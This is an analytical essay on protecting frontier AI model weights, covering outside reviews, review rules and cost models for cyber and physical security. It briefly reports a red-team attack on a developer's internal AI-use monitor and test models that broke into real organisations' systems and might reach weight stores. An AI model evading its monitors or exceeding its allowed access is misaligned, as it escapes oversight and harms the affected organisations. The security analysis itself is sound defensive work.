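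Anthropic's published definitions leave unclear whether the standard covers a technician who replaces server parts. The technician has access to a "system that processes model weights" in the ordinary sense, but has no login. If physical access counts, the technician is a sophisticated insider, so the standard doesn't require protection against them. The charge then fails on a technicality that should worry anyone who cares about the weights. If only logins count, the standard covers the technician, and Anthropic needs evidence that its partners' buildings would stop one. The employee took the second, more demanding reading.

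Most of the ten controls would do little against such a technician. The technician could take weights without making a request that a second employee must approve, and could avoid network egress limits by carrying hardware out. Encryption with well-protected keys would help, and confidential computing would help less. Beyond that, protection depends on the partner's locks, badge records and handling of old drives, which only Anthropic and the partner can see. The critics are right that the public evidence has a gap, but that does not show a breach occurred, and no public case involves a partner's technician taking a frontier developer's weights.

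### Outside reviews so far

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risks of automating research. The review did not cover weight security, but its method is worth copying. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on information outsiders can't see. Because Anthropic planned to change the report in response, METR published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision. It recommends the first, which lets readers see what the company had written before anyone challenged it.

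A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The account on rud.is doesn't describe the vulnerabilities. This kind of test is much closer to what an owner of model weights needs than reading is, because someone tried to get past the defence and reported where it failed.

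Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, reported in April 2025 on the security of AI laboratories and data centres, including physical weaknesses. According to the summary in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), it found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre and that Chinese-made parts could provide hidden access. Such attacks would be sabotage and would not give anyone the weights, but hidden access could. The magazine adds that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to important intellectual property, including weights, which is a judgement about capability and not a documented theft.

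TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which covers the same report, attributes some of this to a former OpenAI researcher, who described two vulnerabilities that would let state-level attackers steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, but the company had not addressed it. This is one person's recollection, but it resembles what happened at Y-12 and the Louvre, where people on site knew about faults long before anyone paid to repair them.

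A test in October 2026 makes the detail about Slack look worse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in third-party software, and that OpenAI also relies on Slack (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*). Slack doesn't hold the weights, but if staff use it to report unfixed security holes, an intruder who can read it has a good list of ways in. A reviewer who looked only at the systems that store weights would probably have left Slack out.

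Suppliers are also easy to overlook. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody reached the weights.

Members of Congress have also asked which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations after its models broke into real organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter published by Casar's office (2026), the members complained that the company had not fully answered their questions, including this one. If a compromised model could reach the stores of weights, an investigation of misbehaving models is also a partial review of weight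 security, but the letter does not establish whether it could.

Ordinary security certificates fill some of the gaps between these reviews. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with standards such as SOC 2 Type 2, under which an accounting firm checks whether controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, 14 of the 93 controls are physical. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a visitor log and locked server rooms without trying to break in, and a certificate covers only the parts of the company that it names.

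### What makes a review compulsory

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the overall risk. Six redacted caveats on weight security don't trigger a review by themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust had not done so for the August report and says he would have liked it to.

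If a review takes place, the rules protect its independence fairly well. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there, and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold, and they publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions. The rule on financial interests has probably become harder to apply since Anthropic went public in November 2026, because a reviewer may own a few shares through a pension fund.

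The same rules are poorly suited to testing the physical security of buildings. They call for reviewers with experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is little help in judging whether a site is secure. Reviewers receive a document and answers to their questions, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, which is too short to test sites in several countries. The policy does let Anthropic divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could hire a specialist for the appendix on weights. Anthropic also commissions a separate check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

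Legal requirements cover more subjects but are vaguer about testing. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so it covers buildings. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders and how they use third parties to assess risks. A company can comply with SB 53 by describing its practices without letting anyone test them, and the law's wording concerns cybersecurity, not physical security such as guards.

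Amodei wants the law to go further. His November essay proposes compulsory audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations. It also proposes embedding assessors in each company, with the access of an employee, to check on site whether people follow the security rules. OpenAI has announced that it will allow embedded evaluators in some form, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. An embedded assessor would notice things that a yearly visitor misses, such as colleagues who approve every request without reading it. But an employee's access does not extend to a cloud partner's data halls, so the dispute about partner staff would remain unless contracts with partners let the assessor in there too.

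### How to commission a review

An owner can avoid most of these ambiguities by settling a few matters in the contract. The matter people raise most often is who chooses and pays the reviewer. A developer that does both can drop a reviewer it finds too harsh. It would cost almost nothing to copy the US grid rule's safeguards, which are an unaffiliated reviewer and written reasons for rejecting advice. A large customer or an insurer could also choose the reviewer while the developer pays.

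Fully independent reviewers are hard to find in such a small field, and the people best able to assess a developer have often worked with one. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights, came from the company now called Irregular, which has since worked with Anthropic on confidential computing. A review should list such connections so that readers can take them into account, though this one isn't a reason to distrust RAND's scale.

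The choice of sites can matter more than the choice of reviewer. Suppose a developer has ten sites, three of them weak, and reviewers always recognise a weak site when they visit. If they pick sites at random, the chance that they miss all three is:

| Sites visited | Chance of finding no weak site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 8% |

If the developer picks the sites, it can keep reviewers from finding anything until they have visited seven. Reviewers should choose at least some of the sites themselves from a complete list of places that hold readable weights, after checking the list for missing places.

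Reviewers who try to break in need to report how often they tried. If testers make $n$ independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every attempted break-in fails, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 95 percent after one attempt, 45 percent after five and 26 percent after ten. A single failed break-in is therefore almost no evidence that a building is secure.

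The testers' effort also limits what they can show. Three people working for three weeks put in nine person-weeks, while an OC3 group of ten people working for four months puts in about 170. A developer that passes the test learns something about how well it would resist opportunistic attackers, but not much about the criminal groups that SL3 should stop. Testers can make up part of the difference if the owner gives them a head start, such as a floor plan, a contractor's badge or an ordinary employee's login. The report should then state what they were given, because failing to break in with that help is stronger evidence of good security than failing without it.

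Many owners hire separate firms to test buildings and networks, which can hide routes that combine physical and network access. Suppose the physical testers reach the data hall in three attempts out of ten and stop there, as their contract requires. The network testers start from the internet and never reach the weights, so both reports look tolerable. If someone in the hall could plug in a device and reach the weights half the time, the combined route would work in about 15 percent of attempts, but neither firm has tested it. A joint exercise, in which the physical team leaves a harmless device for the network team to use, would reveal this route. The owner can fund the exercise as a shared physical and cyber measure.

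The contract should include a second visit, because owners can leave known faults unrepaired. A reviewer who returns after three months can record how many of the reported faults remain, and the owner can publish that number without revealing to thieves where the faults are.

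## Whether cyber protection of weights has been under-funded

People who call AI developers' security under-funded may be applying different tests. Some mean that a developer spends less than its own published goals require. Others mean that it spends less than it would if it had to pay for the harm a theft does to other people. Advocates of physical security ask whether the next dollar would do more good if spent on physical rather than cyber protection. Each test needs its own evidence, because a developer can meet its own modest goal and still spend far too little from the public's point of view.

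### What developers have disclosed

Frontier developers do not seem to publish budgets for protecting weights. The nearest thing to one is a forecast in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that its ASL-3 standard would need roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees in "security and security-adjacent work". Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around public goals and risk reports.

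Press coverage of Anthropic's stock market filing allows a rough conversion into money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. These figures imply a workforce of a little over 5,000, so 5 to 10 percent would be about 250 to 500 people. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is $250 million to $500 million a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the security staff would cost between 1 and 3 percent as much as the computing.

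This estimate could be too low because it leaves out guards, security software and the extra chips that confidential computing may need. It could also be too high because it includes people who protect customer data and other things besides weights.

The share of staff working on security is becoming a weaker measure of effort. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A security team that grows only as fast as the company has far more code to protect per person, unless AI also does much of the checking.

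Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

The effort began in early April, and most teams had met the criteria by early summer. It therefore does not appear to have been a response to Anthropic's models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests, although the post appeared after those incidents. If all 150 engineers had worked on security, they would have enlarged a team of 250 to 500 by 30 to 60 percent for a few months. The real increase was smaller, because some of them worked on reliability and privacy.

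Comparable figures for other developers are hard to find. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times in December included no staffing or spending figures, and its budget can't be worked out from its slower releases and offline training.

Anthropic, at least, has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It has promised far more than that to its computing suppliers over the coming years, but $500 million a year for security would be less than half a percent of its cash. Engineers' time is probably much scarcer than money, and this affects which kinds of protection the company can most easily buy more of.

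### Spending against the developer's own goals

Anthropic is the easiest developer to check against its own security goals because it publishes them with dates and records any changes to them. A developer that has made no public commitment on weight security can't be shown to have missed one, however little it spends.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that frontier models need security far above ordinary commercial practice. It called for nobody to have persistent access to critical systems and for staff to have to ask a colleague for temporary access. Anthropic was then putting this into practice and thought that even small laboratories could do the same. It also admitted that putting security second can be tempting when everything is going well.

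The effort Anthropic began in April 2026 included reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. So some standing access had either remained until then or returned as AI agents multiplied. The effort also set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic had cited limits on the amount of outgoing traffic as a main protection since May 2025, but such limits protect less if software can still send that traffic anywhere.

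Anthropic says its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. This is good evidence that, by the company's own standard, security had too few people before April. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the company then moved staff to close the gap.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of retired targets, describes a plan to build a small copy of the company's working environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections and matching physical security. The table shows the project's history through 2026, based on the archive and the update log in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026).

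| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Listed the secure environment as a candidate project |
| 2 April | Chose it, with a first phase due on 15 May, and warned that other work might take priority later |
| 5 May | Moved the first phase to 30 September, to put the people on general hardening |
| 30 September | Finished the goal |
| 19 October | Reported a working prototype, but little work on its physical controls "in favor of other work" |
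| 19 October | Added data-centre physical security to its general hardening goal |

The first phase was only an inventory of the parts needed, with an early estimate of cost and time, so delaying it by four and a half months would matter little if the people did something more useful. Anthropic judged that general hardening would bring larger safety benefits, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Under the levelling rule, if an attacker would choose the easiest route, a defender should fix many ordinary weaknesses before building an extreme defence.

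The October result was also better than the doubts in May suggested. The company has begun putting the controls from its inventory into production, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It spent most of its effort finding out how much such an environment reduces productivity, the question on which RAND's experts had disagreed most.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its general hardening goal is to finish "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by 1 July 2027. If that automation happens in early 2027, the company could have its most valuable model several months before it finishes the planned protection, which is a bigger worry than the delay. The company may finish early, as it did with a goal on testing its safeguards.

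The goal has also changed. In May 2025 the policy required at least protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected to require the same for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry at similar thresholds. Anthropic will pursue that level but won't promise to meet it alone. It reasons that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace.

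That argument may be right about pausing, but it makes the comparison with the company's own goals much less informative, because a developer can close a gap by lowering the goal. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can truthfully say that it plans to maintain and improve its present protections, whereas the May 2025 policy would require defences against states by the time its models crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says it doesn't have them.

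CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about these same attackers. The company names nation states and insiders among those who could reach its models, and describes people who might seek jobs there under false identities. Its current standard does not cover the most dangerous attackers in either group. So by its own account, Anthropic roughly meets its own minimum, but cyber protection is under-funded relative to the protection it says its future models will need.

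### Counting the harm to other people

The basic Gordon–Loeb model counts only the firm's own loss. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended it to losses that fall on outsiders. If $L_P$ is the firm's possible loss and $L_E$ is the possible loss to everyone else, society does best when the firm chooses its spending $z$ to maximise

$$[v - S(z,v)](L_P + L_E) - z.$$

As before, $v$ is the chance of a breach with no new spending and $S$ is the chance after spending $z$. For the same kinds of curve as in the original model, outsiders' losses justify extra spending of at most 37 percent of their expected loss.

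Suppose a developer faces a 5 percent chance of theft in a year, and a theft would cost it $10 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million, so under the 37 percent bound it should spend no more than about $184 million. If the theft would also do $90 billion of harm to other people, the total expected loss is $5 billion, and the ceiling rises to about $1.84 billion. These figures are invented, and the counterexamples to the bound apply here too.

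How much the developer should spend, up to the ceiling, depends on how much protection each dollar buys. The next table uses the exponential curve from the worked budget with three different prices for halving the risk.

| Spending that halves the risk | Best for the developer alone | Best for everyone | Remaining risk, developer's choice | Remaining risk, everyone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
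| $35 million | $115 million | $230 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $127 million | $184 million | $607 million | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| $347 million | Nothing | $1,151 million | 5% | 0.5% |

In each row, a developer acting in its own interest leaves ten times as much risk as would be best for the public, because the total loss is ten times the developer's. The spending gap varies much more. The developer still spends half the right amount when protection is cheap, but spends nothing when it is expensive, even though more than $1 billion of spending would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The gap is probably widest for defences against states, because they are expensive.

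*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) says that private firms may rationally under-invest in security when some of the harm falls on outsiders. The developer's own loss may also be smaller than it looks. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that a company may suffer no financial or reputational loss if the public never learns of a theft (*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). State agencies aim for secret thefts, so $10 billion may be too high an estimate of the developer's loss in the case that matters most.

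Making developers pay for some of the harm would narrow the gap. In the middle row of the table, if a court made the developer pay half of outsiders' losses, the developer's best spending would rise from $184 million to about $497 million, closing 74 percent of the gap. But the developer would pay only if someone discovered the theft and traced the harm back to it. If that happened only one time in ten, and the developer then paid for all of outsiders' losses, its best spending would be about $302 million, closing 28 percent of the gap.

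*Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) used legal cases to estimate how large such outside losses are and how much of them the law makes firms bear. It also extended the model to attacks that move from one victim to another. This is important for weights because a state that can't steal one company's model may steal a rival's. If half the thieves one developer turns away succeed elsewhere, its spending protects outsiders only about half as well as the table suggests. The same money does more good if all the leading developers spend it at once, which supports a common rule more than it supports blaming one company.

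People who want more spending mostly argue that developers are doing too little. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to the Free Press Journal. Brianna Rosen thinks that even full SL3 would be well below what a developer needs against China. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments to help developers decide what to buy. RAND's researchers had already judged in 2024 that frontier developers had not fully adopted any of the urgent recommendations.

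These people know the threat well, but they are judging the level of protection rather than the budget. A developer near SL3 may have spent plenty but spent it badly, or it may need years of work that more money wouldn't speed up. The December ratings are compatible with either. The argument from harm to outsiders is firmer because it doesn't depend on inspecting anyone's systems. If a theft would do serious harm that the developer doesn't pay for, the developer has too little reason to prevent it. This argument doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and there are several reasons to think it is smaller than $1 billion a year.

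### The replies

Strict security slows research, which Brundage considers its main drawback, well above the expense of hardware and salaries. He thinks a measure that halved a company's speed or drove its researchers to a competitor would be untenable. Most measures do much less, but adopting them all at once would be disruptive, so companies add protection gradually.

A developer can put a rough limit on how much delay it should accept to protect its lead. Suppose a state trails it by eight months and could erase that lead by stealing the weights. With a 5 percent yearly chance of theft, preventing every theft saves an expected 0.4 months of lead a year. A developer that cared only about its lead should therefore refuse any measure that slows its work by more than about 3 percent. At a 25 percent yearly chance, the limit would be about 17 percent.

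This makes the reply quite strong if only the race matters. In that case, a developer with a low risk of theft would be right to refuse a 10 percent slowdown. The critics' case therefore depends on the risk being much higher, or on harm to outsiders that could justify the delay.

Some of the delay is also avoidable. Brundage points out that single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, made companies more secure and saved time. He wants governments and charities to pay for shared tools, such as well-documented software that lets employees use and adapt a model without access to its files. If five developers shared one tool, each would bear a fifth of the cost of building it, but no single developer has much reason to pay for the benefit to the other four.

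**States may succeed anyway.** Brundage calls people who hold this view "security doomers". He accepts much of their evidence, including the theft of millions of US security clearance applications and the sabotage of Iran's heavily protected uranium plant at Natanz. But he argues that a developer doesn't have to protect everything. He thinks research ideas will leak, but that weights are large enough for limits on outbound data to work, and that almost nobody needs to handle them directly.

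Brundage also points to things that owners do protect for decades, such as nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure web traffic. Neither is a perfect match for model weights. The most important keys are tiny and sit in a few devices that staff rarely touch, whereas thousands of servers hold a popular model in memory all day. Brundage replies that nuclear weapons also have to be ready for use at any time, which is true, but they don't have to process requests from the public.

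The stronger part of his argument is that protection can work without being perfect. He aims to make theft cost much more than training a comparable model, so that a thief might as well train one. Even if theft costs less than that, delaying it is useful. If a state has an 80 percent chance of stealing the weights in any year, it has a 66 percent chance of doing so within eight months. Cutting the yearly chance to 40 percent lowers the eight-month chance to 29 percent. The state would probably still succeed eventually, but by then the model might be old.

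A rival can imitate a model through distillation, which is cheaper than stealing its weights. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other AI laboratories that train on its models' responses. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Only part of that money can have come from imitators, since customers break the terms in other ways too. But if imitators paid even a tenth of it, they spent around $200 million, compared with the $10 million budget that RAND gives an OC4 operation, so on those figures imitation costs more than theft. Imitators accept the higher price because buying answers is easy and far less risky than breaking in.

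Brundage thinks people overstate how well imitation works. He notes that even if DeepSeek partly imitated an OpenAI model, its own model still scored below OpenAI's best on several tests. An imitator also learns only from the answers a company is willing to sell. Anthropic filters its public service to block help with biological weapons, so an imitator should get little of that help, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards. Imitation therefore weakens the commercial case for protecting weights much more than it weakens the case based on harm to outsiders.

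A developer also earns money from customers who imitate its model, but not from thieves who steal the weights. Tighter checks on customers reduce its revenue, which gives it some incentive not to impose them.

**A stolen model soon loses its lead.** In early 2025, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Moonshot's claims for its Kimi K3 suggest that open-weight models are also close behind in some areas. If a capability becomes public within months, a theft only makes the danger arrive sooner.

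This could greatly reduce the harm that the theft causes outsiders. Suppose the invented $90 billion of harm builds up evenly over five years, and open-weight models match the stolen one after eight months. The theft then causes only the first eight months of harm, or $12 billion. The expected loss to everyone falls to $1.1 billion, and the ceiling on spending falls from $1.84 billion to about $405 million. That is still more than twice the $184 million that the developer's own loss would justify.

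The relevant lag is in dangerous abilities, and it may be longer than the lag on general tests if the makers of open models remove risky material from their training data. The reply also assumes a single theft. State intruders often go unnoticed for years, and one who stays can keep up by taking each new model as it appears. Removing intruders quickly is therefore worth more than the short life of any one model suggests.

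Together, the replies lower the amount of extra spending that harm to outsiders can justify, perhaps by a lot. They reduce it to zero only if open models match the frontier almost at once or a theft would hurt only the developer. Cyber protection of weights is probably under-funded once harm to others is counted, and the yearly shortfall could be anywhere from tens of millions of dollars to more than a billion.

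### Whether the physical side is the neglected one

Some of the same evidence suggests that buildings and hardware have had even less attention than networks. Anthropic's 2023 recommendations included two-person approval and secure software development, neither of which involves a building. The six results it listed from the 2026 hardening effort are all digital, as are the ten controls in its appendix on weights. The secure prototype was supposed to include physical controls, but the company put them aside.

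Anthropic added physical security to its goals in October because, it says, the area matters more as it builds its own data centres and makes more use of bare-metal machines, which are whole servers without a cloud provider's software layer. Until recently its landlords supplied most of the guards, so its own security projects were bound to be mostly digital. The low profile of physical security in its plans need not mean that the buildings were badly guarded.

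But outsiders know least about how Anthropic's partners guard their buildings. The May 2025 policy already required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, and it named physical security among the expected measures, but this has produced no public evidence about any partner's building. The number of partners is also growing. Mint lists large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, among others, and puts the value of Anthropic's long-term purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that total will pay for guards.

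Brundage's picture of success also includes physical protection. He would have staff check the cables into a data centre for tampering, and let nobody near the chips unless several people know exactly what they are doing and watch them. He relies mainly on chips that don't reveal weights even to someone who has physical possession of them, with "guns, guards, and gates" as a further layer. Such chips were not ready when he wrote. He reported that their confidential computing features could not handle production-size models and had not been tested enough. Performance has improved since then, but chip makers still don't promise protection against physical attacks, so physical security is more important than he hoped.

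There is also a strong case against moving money from cyber to physical protection. Over half of the attack routes on RAND's list are remote, and the best-documented losses of weights involved no physical break-in. Brundage himself observes that attackers usually exploit software or deceive people, so a developer that neglected its networks to fund physical protection would be preparing for the rarer kind of attack.

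The useful comparison is therefore between the next dollar spent on cyber protection and the next dollar spent on physical protection, and it depends on facts about particular buildings. Suppose a developer has an extra $20 million and faces an attacker who takes the easier route. A remote attack has a 10 percent chance of success. The developer also uses a partner's site that it has never assessed, where it thinks the chance of physical theft is equally likely to be 5 percent or 30 percent. Spending reduces these chances as it did in the worked budget, so halving the remote chance costs $34.7 million and halving the chance at the site costs $6.9 million.

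| Plan | Attacker's chance if the site is sound | Attacker's chance if the site is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million on remote protection | 6.7% | 30% | 18.4% |
| $20 million on the site | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $1 million on an assessment, then the best split | 6.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% |

Spending only on the networks comes out worst because it does nothing about a weak site. It would beat spending on the site without an assessment only if the chance that the site is weak were below about 14 percent. Paying for the assessment first beats both, because it costs little and the developer can then put the money where it's needed. One US utility expected to pay contractors about $270,000 for its work under the grid rule, so $1 million is probably more than one site needs.

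Physical measures have another advantage for a company with plenty of cash and too few engineers. A contractor can build a cage or guard a door without taking a researcher away from a model, whereas every new access rule takes some of the staff's time. If that time is the limit, a developer should buy somewhat more physical protection than a comparison of dollar costs alone would suggest. This applies to guarded doors and locked racks, but not to strict searches or a ban on personal devices, which would slow researchers too.

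Nobody outside the companies can show whether cyber protection is under-funded or over-funded relative to what the same money would buy in physical protection. According to the public record, Anthropic planned its digital security work in detail and turned to data-centre security late. Whether this left the data centres poorly protected depends on response times and barriers at partner sites, which Anthropic could measure for much less than the cost of its hardening effort. Roughly 150 engineers at $1 million a year each cost about $12.5 million a month, which would pay for assessments of more than forty sites at the utility's price.
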